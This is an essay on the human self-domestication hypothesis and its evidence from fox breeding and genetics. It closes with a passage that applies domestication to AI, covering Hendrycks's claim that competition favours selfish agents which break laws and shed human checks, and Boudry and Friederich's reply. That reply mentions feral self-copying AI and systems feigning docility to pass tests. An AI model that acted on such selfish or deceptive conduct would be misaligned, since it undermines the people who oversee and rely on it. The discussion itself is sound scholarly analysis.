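# Human self-domestication as an analogy for selecting cooperative AI

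## The hypothesis that humans tamed themselves

Human self-domestication is the hypothesis that people became less aggressive because aggressive individuals left fewer descendants, without any outside breeder deciding who reproduced. Some writers on artificial intelligence draw on domestication, and a few on the human case in particular, to argue that developers can make AI more docile and cooperative by choosing which systems to copy and which to drop over successive versions. Researchers still dispute the human hypothesis, including what its terms mean.

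Domestication usually means heritable change in a population that humans breed, or that lives under human influence. Tame mammals are said to share a "domestication syndrome" of traits such as floppy ears, white patches, shorter faces and smaller brains, though few species have all of them. Self-domestication is evolution towards lower aggression without a breeder. The best-known statement of the human case is *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), a book by the Harvard primatologist Richard Wrangham. To include self-domestication, Wrangham (2021) removed the requirement of human involvement from the definition of domestication in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*. He counts any fall in a species' propensity for impulsive attack as domestication if another species caused it, and as self-domestication otherwise.

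*Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* (Del Savio and Mameli, 2020) traces the debate over whether humans are domesticated to the naturalist Johann Friedrich Blumenbach, who wrote in 1795 that humans are "far more domesticated" than other animals. Charles Darwin disagreed, because he thought domestication required someone to choose which individuals bred, and nobody had controlled human breeding for long. The one exception he mentioned was the Prussian king Frederick William I, who matched his tall grenadiers with tall wives, but this scheme was too small and brief to change anything. Darwin did see resemblances between people and domestic animals, but he treated them as fallible clues. Wrangham's definition of domestication doesn't require a breeder, so his theory has to explain what did the selecting instead.

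### Two kinds of aggression

Wrangham's paradox is that humans are both unusually peaceful and unusually dangerous. Wrangham (2019) reports in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* that people fight within their own groups two to three orders of magnitude less often than wild chimpanzees or bonobos do. Yet hunter-gatherers die in conflicts between groups at rates of the same order of magnitude as chimpanzees, which are known for raiding their neighbours.

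The two facts are compatible if there is more than one kind of aggression. *Two types of aggression in human evolution* (Wrangham, 2018) distinguishes reactive from proactive aggression. Reactive aggression is an impulsive, emotional attack in response to a threat, insult or frustration. Proactive aggression is a planned attack in pursuit of a goal, often by a coalition and at low risk to the attackers. Humans have a low propensity for reactive aggression and a high propensity for proactive aggression, so Rousseau, who thought people naturally gentle, and Hobbes, who thought them naturally violent, were each partly right.

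Biology and psychology had used this distinction for decades before Wrangham brought it into the debate on human evolution. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *How violence pointed to virtue* (2019), he cited work on rats in a Budapest laboratory, where both kinds of attack involve the same brain regions but different wiring between them. If the wiring differs, selection can reduce one propensity without changing the other. Clinicians are less sure of the boundary. *Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders* (2024) describes a dispute over sorting people strictly into the two classes, since one person can show both. Wrangham's argument survives that objection because it requires the genetic influences on the two behaviours to be separable, which they can be even if the same person is capable of both.

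It is less clear how far proactive and reactive aggression diverged in humans. *The Goodness Paradox*, a lecture by Wrangham (2021) with the same title as his book, described humans as having more proactive aggression and less reactive aggression than other primates. The evidence that proactive aggression rose is weaker than the evidence that reactive aggression fell, because chimpanzees also carry out planned killings and humans may simply have kept the trait. Wrangham's mechanism requires only that proactive aggression persisted.

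### How killing bullies could tame a species

The mechanism builds on the work of the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who studied how small societies keep would-be tyrants in check. Its fullest step-by-step version comes from Wrangham (2021), in *The Execution Hypothesis for the Evolution of a Morality of Fairness*. In this reconstruction, the ancestors of *Homo sapiens* lived in groups of perhaps 20 to 30 half a million years ago. One alpha male dominated each group because he had beaten every challenger in one-on-one fights. He took food and mates by force when he wanted, and a violent temper was an advantage.

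Then, between 400,000 and 300,000 years ago, language became good enough for subordinate males to conspire. They could name a victim, find out whether others shared their resentment, and agree on a time and place. Chimpanzees cannot do this. Wrangham reviewed 13 severe gang attacks by chimpanzees on males of their own group. Alpha males were among the attackers six times and the victims three times, and whoever was alpha afterwards had led the attack. Chimpanzee gangs therefore defend or replace a despot without ending the despot's role, whereas Boehm had thought that chimpanzees, like humans, singled out bullies for attack.

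Planning also made killing easier and less risky. Conspirators can wait until the victim cannot fight back, and they need no special weapons. Wrangham told the Harvard Gazette that five chimpanzees against one are enough, since four can each hold a limb while the fifth does the damage. Planning also resolves what he calls the execution paradox, the puzzle of how executions carried out by violent people could make a species gentler. The executioners' violence is proactive, while their typical victim was a man who lashed out, so the killings removed reactive aggressors and spared planners.

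A bully who died early had fewer children than he otherwise would have, so whatever gene variants inclined him to quick violence became rarer. The men in the coalition wanted to be rid of a tyrant, and the change in later generations was an unintended by-product.

In the last step, everyone else came under the same threat, because a coalition that can safely kill the strongest man in the group can kill anybody. It became dangerous to be a persistent troublemaker, to hoard food or to defy the men in charge. Guilt, shame and concern for reputation helped people stay out of trouble, and Wrangham argues that these moral emotions evolved for that reason. The norms they protected served the male alliance first. Some, such as a ban on murder, helped the whole group, while others, such as male dominance over women, helped the men. So the mechanism selects for two traits, a slower temper and a readiness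 to conform to whoever holds power, and a person could have either without the other.

Wrangham dates the start of self-domestication from fossils about 315,000 years old, found at Jebel Irhoud in Morocco. They have shorter faces, smaller teeth and weaker brow ridges than earlier humans, which he reads as the first signs of the domestication syndrome in our species. That leaves roughly 12,000 generations for selection to work. The date is also his main argument that language, rather than weapons, triggered the process. Sophisticated spears existed by 400,000 years ago, other human species apparently had lethal weapons too, and arrows appear only 60,000 to 70,000 years ago, so no advance in weaponry coincides with the change in the skeleton. Language leaves no comparable record, and Wrangham concedes that nobody has explained why it should have become sophisticated in our lineage before self-domestication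 began, and not in Neanderthals.

His evidence that people behave this way comes from small-scale societies. Anthropologists have recorded capital punishment among hunter-gatherers on every continent where they have studied them. A man who tries to dominate his band first meets criticism, ridicule, mocking songs or ostracism. If he persists, the others may kill him, often by delegating one of his own kinsmen to ambush him. A man who kills without the community's consent may become the next target. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which the rank and file jointly dominate anyone who tries to rise above them.

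### Selection for friendliness

Brian Hare, an evolutionary anthropologist at Duke University who worked with Wrangham on bonobos, and his colleague Vanessa Woods instead emphasize friendliness. In *Survival of the Friendliest* (2020), they argue that a remarkable kind of friendliness is why *Homo sapiens* outlasted at least four other human species. In Scientific American's *Humans Evolved to Be Friendly*, they identify its core as cooperative communication, the ability to work out a shared goal with another person, even a stranger, and pursue it together.

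Hare and Woods also use anatomy to date the change, but their evidence points to a later period. Hare, Steven Churchill and Robert Cieri compared skulls from before and after 80,000 years ago. In the later skulls, the brow ridges projected 40 percent less, and the faces were 10 percent shorter and 5 percent narrower. Hare and Woods take this as a sign of falling testosterone, and the rounded human skull as a possible sign of rising serotonin. Inferring hormones from bone, and temperament from hormones, is indirect, and they note that testosterone does not directly cause aggression. The archaeology fits their timing better. After 80,000 years ago, new technologies no longer repeatedly appear in the record and then vanish, and after 50,000 years ago, shell jewellery turns up hundreds of miles inland. They connect this to a new social category, the intragroup stranger, someone people have never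 met but recognise as a member of their own group by dress, speech or belief.

This friendliness also made people more willing to do violence to outsiders who seemed to threaten their group, because they had come to feel for group members what they felt for family. The hormone oxytocin strengthens bonds and also promotes aggression in defence of them; hamster mothers given extra oxytocin are more likely to attack a threatening male. In *The Friendliest Human*, a talk on the same theory, Hare argued that the mechanisms for friendliness evolved to switch off when people perceive a threat to their group.

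The two accounts differ on how selection happened. Wrangham argues that coalitions of men killed the worst offenders. Hare and Woods think selection needed no executions, because friendlier people benefited from larger networks and shared inventions, much as the boldest and mildest wolves benefited from scavenging around human camps. The accounts also differ on which trait was selected. For Wrangham it was a reduced tendency to lash out, which people can have without liking others, whereas for Hare and Woods it was an active attraction to others together with skill in reading their intentions. Finally, Wrangham holds that planned killing came first and caused the taming, while Hare and Woods hold that a new hostility to outsiders grew out of affection within the group.

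Wrangham insists that force was necessary because the benefits of cooperation do not protect cooperators. He made this argument against a related theory by the psychologist Michael Tomasello, in which people who shared food and work became the preferred partners. Wrangham replied that a strong enough despot does not need partners, because he can seize what others produce, as a male lion feeds on kills that females bring down. Hare and Woods also have to explain what would stop such a despot. Hare has also proposed that bigger brains brought more self-control, but Wrangham answers that a self-controlled alpha would still profit from meeting every challenge with violence. He allows that choosing friendly partners could matter a good deal once coalitions had broken the alphas' power, so the two kinds of selection may have worked one after the other.

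### Objections to the execution mechanism

Many critics accept that humans became tamer but doubt that executions caused it. Their first doubt is whether executions were common enough. Power (2019), an anthropologist who studies hunter-gatherers, cited Richard Lee's record of killings among the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari in *The Goodness Paradox*, a review of the book. Lee counted 25 murders in 50 years, and only five, or one a decade, were premeditated sneak attacks. Konner (2019), who lived for two years with the !Kung, the wider group to which the Ju/'hoansi belong, also described collective killings of violent men as rare in *A Bold New Theory Proposes That Humans Tamed Themselves*. Figures for the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, are lower still. Kimbrough, Myers and Robson (2021), in *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication*, cite a study of 87 deaths among males aged 15 to 54 over 80 years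 of forest life. Only one was a homicide by a member of the same band, and the victim was a teenager.

In a passage of the book that Del Savio and Mameli quote, Wrangham calls it impossible to quantify past executions or the selection they produced. He argues instead that because human societies lack primate-style alpha males, who are reactive aggressors, something must have removed them. Low modern execution counts do not refute this, since a population that has been taming itself for 12,000 generations should contain few men whom anyone needs to kill. But by the same reasoning, almost no count an anthropologist could make today would refute the mechanism.

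Even rare killings could, in principle, change a population's genes given enough time. Suppose carriers of a gene variant had, averaged over both sexes, one in a thousand fewer surviving children. Over 12,000 generations of steady selection, the ratio of that variant to the alternative would fall by a factor of more than 100,000. But nobody knows whether executions had even that small an effect. It depends on how heritable the victims' tempers were and how many children they already had when they died. Wrangham himself has asked for calculations of the execution rate needed to produce the anatomical changes.

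It is also uncertain whether subordinates would have killed a selfish alpha, and who would have ruled afterwards. Wrangham assumes that subordinates always gain from removing such an alpha if they can do it at little risk to themselves, but admits that formal models have not yet established this. A strong leader is sometimes useful to the people under him. Kimbrough and colleagues ask why a few violent brothers could not have protected one another and dominated the rest of the band. Wrangham's account partly answers this, because each member of the alliance is vulnerable to the others and cannot safely bully them. But the alliance could still bully everyone outside it, and on his own reading of human history it often did.

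The evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson argues in *Group Selection in Every Way Except Using the Words* that this explanation assumes group selection without saying so. Punishing a bully benefits the whole group, including those who stayed at home while others took the risk. Punishers therefore gain no advantage over non-punishers within their group, and Wilson concludes that the habit spreads because groups with enough punishers do better than groups without them. Wrangham rejects group selection because human groups rarely die out and constantly exchange members, and he stresses that a well-planned killing carries little risk for the killers. Wilson thinks low risk only makes group selection easier. The dispute is partly about words, since Wilson counts any set of people who affect one another's fitness as a group, while Wrangham means breeding communities.

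Kimbrough and colleagues also doubt the timing. They cite a proposal that human language may have consisted of two-word compounds until as late as 200,000 years ago, which would have been too simple to organise a coup against a dangerous man with. They propose instead that elders killed or neglected the infants of violent parents, which would have been safer and needed hardly any grammar. They call their evidence largely circumstantial. If elders also noticed that children took after their parents, this would have been closer to deliberate breeding than anything in Wrangham's version.

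Power's main criticism is that Wrangham leaves out women. She argues that mothers had the most to lose from bullies and could resist them by sharing childcare with female relatives, refusing sex, and preferring men who hunted and helped. Konner also thinks that young women and their parents, by choosing milder husbands, would have exerted steadier pressure than occasional executions. Wrangham replies that female choice is weak where males can coerce females. Aggressive chimpanzee and baboon males mate with females who resist them, and alphas generally father the largest share of offspring. In his view, women's choices became powerful only after men had grown milder.

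That reply works against the idea of a woman choosing alone, but less well against the idea of women acting together. Wrangham finds no consistent evidence that hunter-gatherer women use coalitions to control violent men, although his own explanation of tameness in bonobos relies on female coalitions. Power, however, reports that BaYaka women in the Congo who hear a neighbour being attacked run in with sticks and beat the man. Wrangham rejects the childcare argument because its proponents place cooperative child-rearing near the start of the genus *Homo*, almost two million years ago, which he argues is too early to explain a change specific to *Homo sapiens*.

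The most far-reaching objection is that people may be peaceful because they learn to be. Shilton, Breski and colleagues (2020), in *Human Social Evolution*, reject the comparison with domestic animals and propose that selection favoured emotional control and plasticity, shaped by social life. On this view, humans inherit an ability to regulate anger according to circumstances, rather than a weaker tendency to become angry. Del Savio and Mameli accept a role for selection but add that people may decline to imitate a domineering man, so his habits could die out even if his genes survive. They also suggest that ridicule and ostracism may have mattered as much as executions. Wrangham replies that no one has shown that ostracism lowers a bully's reproductive success unless it is backed by the threat of death. He also cites helpful tendencies in infants, who have had little time to learn them,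 and a change in the skeleton that began before there is clear evidence of sophisticated culture.

None of this evidence measures aggression directly. The most direct fossil test so far is a comparison of head injuries in *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals, who supposedly never tamed themselves. The injury rate was the same in both, about 5 percent. Wrangham considers the result inconclusive, because hunting accidents leave similar marks and lighter skulls may break more easily. His case for a genetic change therefore depends on the physical resemblance between humans and tame animals, and on whether selection for tameness produces the traits they share.

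## Foxes, bonobos and genes: what selection for tameness does

The best evidence that selecting for tameness also changes the body comes from a fox-breeding experiment in Novosibirsk, Siberia. The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began it in 1959 to find out why domestic animals as different as dogs, pigs and goats share traits such as white patches and floppy ears. He suspected that the decisive trait in each species was tolerance of people, and that selecting for it also produced the others.

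*Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999), by Belyaev's successor, describes the method. Belyaev started with 30 males and 100 vixens, most of them from a commercial fur farm in Estonia and already tamer than wild foxes. When a pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it, and repeated the test every month until the pup was six or seven months old. The team then graded the foxes. Those in Class III fled or bit, those in Class II put up with handling, and those in Class I wagged their tails and whined. By the sixth generation, some foxes were so eager for human contact that they sniffed and licked the experimenters like dogs, and the team added an "elite" class above Class I for them.

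Selection was severe. In the years before 1999, the team allowed at most 4 or 5 percent of males and about 20 percent of females to breed. They did not train the foxes and kept their contact with people brief, so that any change would come from inheritance. To check this, they swapped newborns between mothers and transplanted embryos, and concluded that genes accounted for about 35 percent of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to people. The institute also kept an unselected control line and bred another line for aggression towards people (Gleeson and Wilson, *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, 2023).

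The tame line changed as follows. The sixth-generation figure comes from Trut's later Scientific American article, *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, and the rest comes from her 1999 paper.

| Generation | Elite foxes | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | |
| 8 to 10 | 18% by the tenth | First white patches, followed by floppy ears and curled tails |
| 12 | | Stress hormones at slightly over half the control level |
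| 15 to 20 | 35% by the twentieth | Shorter legs and tails, underbites and overbites |
| 28 to 35 | 70 to 80% | Stress hormones halved again |

The selected foxes were tamer partly because their fear developed later. Ordinary farm-fox pups begin to show fear at six weeks, but the selected pups did so at nine weeks or later, which gave them longer to get used to people. The bodily changes were much rarer than the tameness. Trut reported that most appeared in anywhere from a few foxes per hundred to a few per ten thousand.

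### What selection needs

The breeder's equation predicts how fast selection will change a trait:

R = h² × S

The selection differential, S, is the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the population they came from. The heritability, h², is roughly the share of the variation that parents pass on through their genes. The response, R, is the change in the average from one generation to the next. Suppose foxes average 4 on a ten-point tameness scale and the breeder picks parents that average 6. If heritability is 0.35, the response is 0.35 × 2 = 0.7, and the next generation should average 4.7.

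If tameness were not heritable, or if tame and fierce foxes had equally many offspring, the average would stay at 4. The equation has no term for a breeder's intentions, so a coalition that killed violent men could also produce a selection differential, though a far smaller one. The fox breeders rejected about 19 of every 20 males, and no anthropologist has suggested that human bands kept anywhere near that share of men from breeding.

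### One cause for many traits

The equation describes change in the selected trait but doesn't explain why ears or coats should change too. Belyaev suggested that the genes controlling hormones and brain chemistry also regulate early development. Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch (2014), in *The "Domestication Syndrome" in Mammals*, proposed a more specific cause, the neural crest, a group of stem cells that forms along the back of the early embryo and migrates through the body. These cells become pigment cells, much of the skull, the precursors of teeth, and the inner part of the adrenal glands, which help produce the body's response to fear and stress.

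On this hypothesis, a breeder who picks the calmest animals tends to pick those with smaller or less active adrenal glands. In some of these animals, the cause is gene variants that reduce the number of neural crest cells reaching their destinations, which also leaves other tissues short of cells. Pigment is lost first in places far from where the cells start, such as the paws and the tip of the tail. Jaws and teeth become smaller, and ears lose their stiffness. Wilkins and his co-authors expected dozens of genes to be involved, each with a small effect, because severe mutations in neural crest genes cause serious disease. The brain does not develop from the neural crest, so they had to explain smaller brains as an indirect effect on brain growth.

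Wrangham proposed the hypothesis with two co-authors. It is important to the human case because, if a shorter face and a calmer temper have the same developmental cause, the shape of a fossil face is evidence about temper.

Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021), in *The neural crest cell hypothesis*, accept that domestic animals share a few changes, in tameness, body size, brain and colour, but they reject this explanation. They point out that many neural crest genes have several functions, but the hypothesis needs single gene variants that alter several traits at once, for example by making an animal both tamer and whiter. There is little direct evidence of any such variants. In crosses between wild and domestic chickens, the genes for different domestic traits at first seemed to lie in the same places. More generations of crossing reshuffled the chromosomes and showed that these were separate,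 neighbouring genes.

Supporters point to genome studies of dogs, cats, horses and rabbits that found signs of past selection on neural crest genes. Johnsson and his co-authors consider this weak evidence because the same genes have other functions. One of the rabbit genes, *SOX2*, also keeps embryonic stem cells from specialising and helps form the central nervous system. Wilkins and his co-authors replied in 2021, according to Gleeson and Wilson, that their hypothesis had stimulated useful research and that others could refute it, for example by showing that domestic embryos have as many neural crest cells as their wild relatives. Counting these cells would test the hypothesis much better than identifying more genes under selection.

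### The foxes before Belyaev

The fox experiment supports a proposed mechanism only if selecting for tameness caused the bodily changes. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces the foxes' ancestry to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where breeders had kept them since the 1880s. Wild foxes rarely bred in captivity and often ate their young, so docile animals probably left more descendants from the start. In 1928 a promoter of the fur trade supplied 65 pairs to the new Soviet industry. Photographs from Canadian farms show foxes resting in people's arms, and one adult with white patches and a floppy ear. Island breeders had deliberately selected for white markings.

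Lord and colleagues then set three conditions for counting a trait as part of the syndrome. It must appear, or quickly become more common, when selection for tameness begins. It must be more common in the selected population than in the unselected one, and within the selected population, tamer animals must be more likely to have it. No trait in the foxes met all three conditions. White patches differed most in frequency, appearing in 12 percent of selected foxes and 1 percent of unselected ones. Curled tails appeared in 9 percent and 1 percent. Ears that stayed floppy past three weeks of age hardly differed, at 0.23 percent and 0.17 percent. Nobody had published data showing that foxes with white patches or curled tails were tamer. In rats bred for tameness, white spotting and low fear were not inherited together in crosses.

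Lord and colleagues attribute the gap in white patches to chance, since a few founders established each population, and add that experimenters who could see an animal's coat might have unintentionally scored the animal differently. Trut had already answered the related charge of inbreeding by pointing out that regular crosses with foxes from other farms kept the probability that a pup had inherited both copies of a gene from the same ancestor between 2 and 7 percent. This low rate of inbreeding limits how far chance could have changed the tame line during the experiment, but it doesn't rule out an effect from which foxes happened to found each line.

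The archaeologist Melinda Zeder replied that domestic traits in the founding foxes cannot disprove the domestication syndrome. Dominic Wright and his colleagues objected that Lord's definition was too narrow, because it included only traits that selection for tameness had produced through shared or neighbouring genes. Gleeson and Wilson accept both replies but point out that traits that existed before the experiment cannot have originated in it. The defenders therefore have a good case that a loose syndrome exists, but a much weaker one that the foxes reveal its cause.

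The clearest result comes from skulls. In *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, Kistner, Zink and colleagues (2021) measured 30 skulls from the tame line, 23 from the unselected line and 20 from wild foxes, nearly all trapped in eastern Canada. The wild skulls differed in shape from both farmed groups about three times as much as the farmed groups differed from each other. Relative to skull size, wild foxes had braincases about 7 percent larger and snouts about 2 percent longer, whereas the two farmed groups barely differed on either measure. The shorter face and smaller braincase therefore came with life on fur farms rather than with Belyaev's selection. Kistner and colleagues conclude that skull shape is not a reliable guide to docility.

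Gleeson and Wilson cite a report that the foxes bred for aggression also had traits of the domestication syndrome. If so, tameness cannot be the whole cause, although it could still contribute if the traits are rarer in the aggressive line. Erin Hecht and colleagues scanned the brains of 30 male foxes for *Neuromorphological Changes Following Selection for Tameness and Aggression in the Russian Farm-Fox Experiment* (2021). Both the tame and the aggressive line had more grey matter than ordinary farm foxes, in largely overlapping regions. This contradicts the expectation that tame animals have smaller brains, and suggests that strong selection for either tameness or aggression can have similar effects on the brain.

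Belyaev's institute also bred rats for tameness and for aggression. *Facial shape differences between rats selected for tame and aggressive behaviors* reports that the two lines had differently shaped faces after 64 generations. With only one line of each kind, it is hard to tell an effect of tameness from chance.

### Changed breeding conditions as a rival explanation

Gleeson and Wilson propose that domestication changes bodies by changing how animals reproduce. Under human control, males no longer win mates by fighting, so large horns, long teeth and heavy skulls lose their advantage. Females can choose among fewer males, and food and danger from predators change. Captivity also puts mothers under stress, and calm mothers raise more young. Different species change in similar ways because they face similar conditions, and they need not share a genetic mechanism. Many of the altered traits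 come from the neural crest simply because much of the vertebrate body does.

Their main example is a colony of wild-caught rats that Helen King and Henry Donaldson kept for 25 generations in the early twentieth century. Only six of the first 20 females bred, and nearly all of those failed to suckle their litters. Later generations bred reliably and lost their fear of people. Some rats had piebald or albino coats or stubby tails, although King wrote that nobody had tried to tame the rats.

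This example is weaker evidence than Gleeson and Wilson need. If calm mothers raised more pups, captivity was selecting for tameness even though King was not. The rats show that tameness can evolve without a breeder selecting for it, but we can't tell from them whether the new coats and tails came from tameness or from some other feature of life in a cage.

The proposal is compatible with human self-domestication but changes how the fossils should be interpreted. Gleeson and Wilson suggest that human faces could have become more lightly built because men gained less from fighting, either because groups punished bullies or because status came to depend on prestige. They also mention shared childcare, which would have changed the pressures on mothers. On this view, a smaller brow ridge is evidence that men gained less from fighting, and only indirectly evidence that people had become calmer.

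### Apes and elephants

Bonobos are the main example of a wild species that may have domesticated itself. In 2012 Hare, Victoria Wobber and Wrangham proposed that female coalitions had kept males from benefiting from aggression in a population descended from chimpanzee-like apes. Bonobos have smaller skulls than chimpanzees and play more as adults. Observers have recorded many killings by chimpanzees but almost none by bonobos.

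In *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees* (2024), Maud Mouginot and colleagues compared everyday aggression in 12 male bonobos at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 14 male chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania. The bonobos had 2.8 times as many aggressive encounters as the chimpanzees, and three times as many that involved physical contact. In both species, the more aggressive males mated more often. Coalitions accounted for about 13 percent of the chimpanzees' aggression and 1 percent of the bonobos'.

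These counts come from one site per species, and they measure matings, not offspring. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the 2012 proposal, which requires aggressive males to reproduce less. They also suggest that the main kind of aggression bonobos lack is violence by male coalitions. Wrangham argues nearly the reverse for humans, that they kept planned killing by coalitions and lost their quick temper. If both descriptions are right, bonobos are a poor model for human self-domestication.

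Limor Raviv and colleagues extended the idea to elephants in *Elephants as an animal model for self-domestication* (2023). They compared published descriptions of elephants, bonobos and humans and found that elephants have many of the features expected from self-domestication, including low aggression, long childhoods, playfulness and complex calls. Genes that other researchers had linked to domestication were also unusually common among those under selection in elephants. The behavioural comparison is reasonable evidence that elephants are sociable and seldom violent, but it doesn't show whether aggressive elephants ever left fewer descendants. The gene comparison is open to Johnsson's objection that such genes have many functions.

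Low aggression can also have other causes. Animals on islands are often docile, and Gleeson and Wilson note that islands may have fewer predators, different food supplies or different competition for mates. Any of these could make a population tame even if its members never punished aggressive individuals.

### Human skulls, genes and brains

Human faces did change in the fossil record, whether at Wrangham's earlier date or Hare and Woods's later one. But Kistner's result makes it risky to infer temperament from those faces. In the one species where researchers selected for tameness and then compared the skulls with those of wild animals, selection made little difference to the face.

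The most direct genetic study is *Dosage analysis of the 7q11.23 Williams region* (2019), by Matteo Zanella and colleagues. People with Williams syndrome lack a stretch of chromosome 7 that includes the gene *BAZ1B*. They have distinctive faces and are often exceptionally friendly to strangers. Zanella's team grew neural crest cells from people with the deletion, people with an extra copy of the same stretch, and people with neither. Reducing *BAZ1B* activity changed how the cells migrated and how active many other genes were. Some of those genes lie near variants that almost all living people carry but Neanderthals and Denisovans lacked.

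This is good evidence that *BAZ1B* helps to shape the human face through the neural crest, and that the genes it influences changed in our lineage. The evidence for a link to temperament is much weaker, because the experiment measured cells in a dish, and the friendliness of people with Williams syndrome could come from any of the two dozen or so other genes they are missing. The experiment also doesn't show why the variants spread. The cause could be selection for a milder temperament, selection on the face itself, or chance.

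Evidence from human brain size is weaker still. Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues argued in 2021 that human brains shrank about 3,000 years ago, but Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no such decline. Even a real decline would have come hundreds of thousands of years too late to mark the start of the process Wrangham describes.

### What counts as domestication

Biologists also disagree about whether to call any of this domestication. When Lord and Elinor Karlsson were publishing a paper on the tame foxes, they could not say whether the animals were domestic, as Brookshire reports in *Dogs. Bedbugs. Corn. They all have this one thing in common* (2025). They and their colleagues then proposed defining a domestic population as a non-human one that has evolved to fit a niche humans create and cannot thrive outside it. Under this definition, dogs, maize, sewer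 rats and bedbugs are domestic, while horses and honeybees are not. Eben Gering, an evolutionary biologist, told Brookshire that the term "obligate synanthrope" already covers such species, and that calling bedbugs domestic would make the existing literature confusing.

In *Response to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'*, Spengler and Oliveira (2026) argue for a definition based on the traits a population has evolved. They object that under Lord's rule a species could become domestic or wild again merely because people destroyed or restored its habitat. Lord's side has a strong reply that if the syndrome is used to decide which animals are domestic, citing those animals as proof of the syndrome is circular. Spengler and Oliveira answer that archaeologists avoid the circle by comparing domestic remains with those of wild ancestors. That answer works for species with a good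 fossil record.

Lord's definition excludes humans because it covers only other species. Purugganan (2022), in *What is domestication?*, defines domestication as a partnership in which one species controls another's fitness in return for resources or services, which also calls human domestication into question. Wrangham's definition includes humans if their propensity for reactive aggression fell, regardless of any changes in their faces. Choosing a definition determines whether to call the change domestication, but not whether it happened or why.

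The claim about behaviour has the strongest support. Foxes became much tamer within about ten generations because breeders selected on a partly heritable temperament, and people fight within their groups far less than chimpanzees or bonobos do. Some of the human difference is plausibly genetic, but nobody has shown this directly. The claim that selection for tameness also shortens the face has lost much of its support, which weakens the dates that Wrangham and Hare inferred from skulls. The fox, ape and gene studies are compatible with several causes of selection for tameness in humans, including executions and mate choice.

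## The argument that AI systems are domesticated

Most writers who apply domestication to AI compare developers to breeders, because developers choose which systems to copy. They seldom mention human self-domestication, which had no breeder. One exception is the pseudonymous blogger xianyangcb, who argues in *Feralisation* that when humans domesticated themselves they came to trust individuals who could do no harm, and that developers train models to be harmless for the same reason. xianyangcb does not test this parallel. The comparison with breeders is more developed, because two philosophers worked it out in reply to a specific claim about natural selection.

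### Why competition might favour selfish AI

The claim comes from *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. The paper starts from three conditions for natural selection set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin. The members of a population must differ, they must pass on some of their differences, and some variants must leave more descendants than others. The conditions don't mention genes, so they can apply to software. Many AI systems exist, developers carry features over from one to the next, and some systems spread while others disappear.

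Hendrycks then argues that competition will favour selfish systems, meaning systems that pursue their own persistence and influence with little regard for people. Suppose one company instructs its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has, plus some illegal ones, so it will sometimes do better. Other companies then copy it or lose business. They also drop human checks that slow their agents down, and eventually let AI systems develop their successors, perhaps producing many generations in minutes. This can happen even if no developer wants a selfish AI, and a few careful developers can't prevent it, because less careful ones outcompete them.

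### The reply from dog breeding

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, so wild wolves and bred spaniels both meet them. Hendrycks's premise covers both cases, but his conclusion holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses and the variants best at surviving persist. Hendrycks had set the distinction aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether a population evolves, but argue that it greatly affects which traits evolve.

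Under the definition used in this argument, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it has escaped that control. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Today's AI systems easily meet the definition. GPT-5, for example, exists because people at OpenAI decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 copied itself and competed with other models.

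This test gives different results from Wrangham's definition, which requires a fall in impulsive aggression. Humans fail the AI writers' test because nobody has controlled human breeding, whereas a weapon that engineers select for lethality passes it. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", and that some breeders have selected dogs for viciousness.

Dogs are nevertheless their main evidence that harsh selection can produce meekness. Owners often kill a dog that attacks people, or at least stop it from breeding, so dogs that are aggressive towards humans leave far fewer offspring. The Siberian fox experiment shows the same effect under controlled conditions. Fierce competition to reproduce therefore doesn't make animals selfish if the gentler ones leave more offspring.

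Hendrycks can answer that competition between companies deprives the breeder of control over selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that markets have made other dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete on safety because passengers avoid those that crash, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt Pan Am. Nuclear power also became safer under strict regulation. They concede that AI is harder to regulate. A reactor can fail in a few well-understood ways, such as losing its coolant, while a general-purpose AI can fail in very many, and its engineers don't fully understand how it works. But breeders' selection wasn't blind, even though they knew nothing of genetics for thousands of years.

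The market argument is the weakest part of the reply. Airline passengers risk dying in a crash and can read about past ones, so they have good reason to reward safety. But a company whose agent quietly breaks the law may profit while other people are harmed. The dog example shows that selection produces whatever the breeder rewards, and Hendrycks argues that companies under pressure will reward results however an agent gets them. The remaining question of what buyers, regulators and courts will reward is economic and can't be answered with biology.

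Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that feral AI would be a grave danger, because blind selection could begin if systems copied themselves without supervision and the copies varied. They add that very capable systems might instead plan their own evolution, and would then be neither domesticated nor blindly selected. A capable system might also feign docility to pass its developers' tests, though Boudry and Friederich argue that it would already need a selfish motive to do so.

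### Breeders and ecosystems

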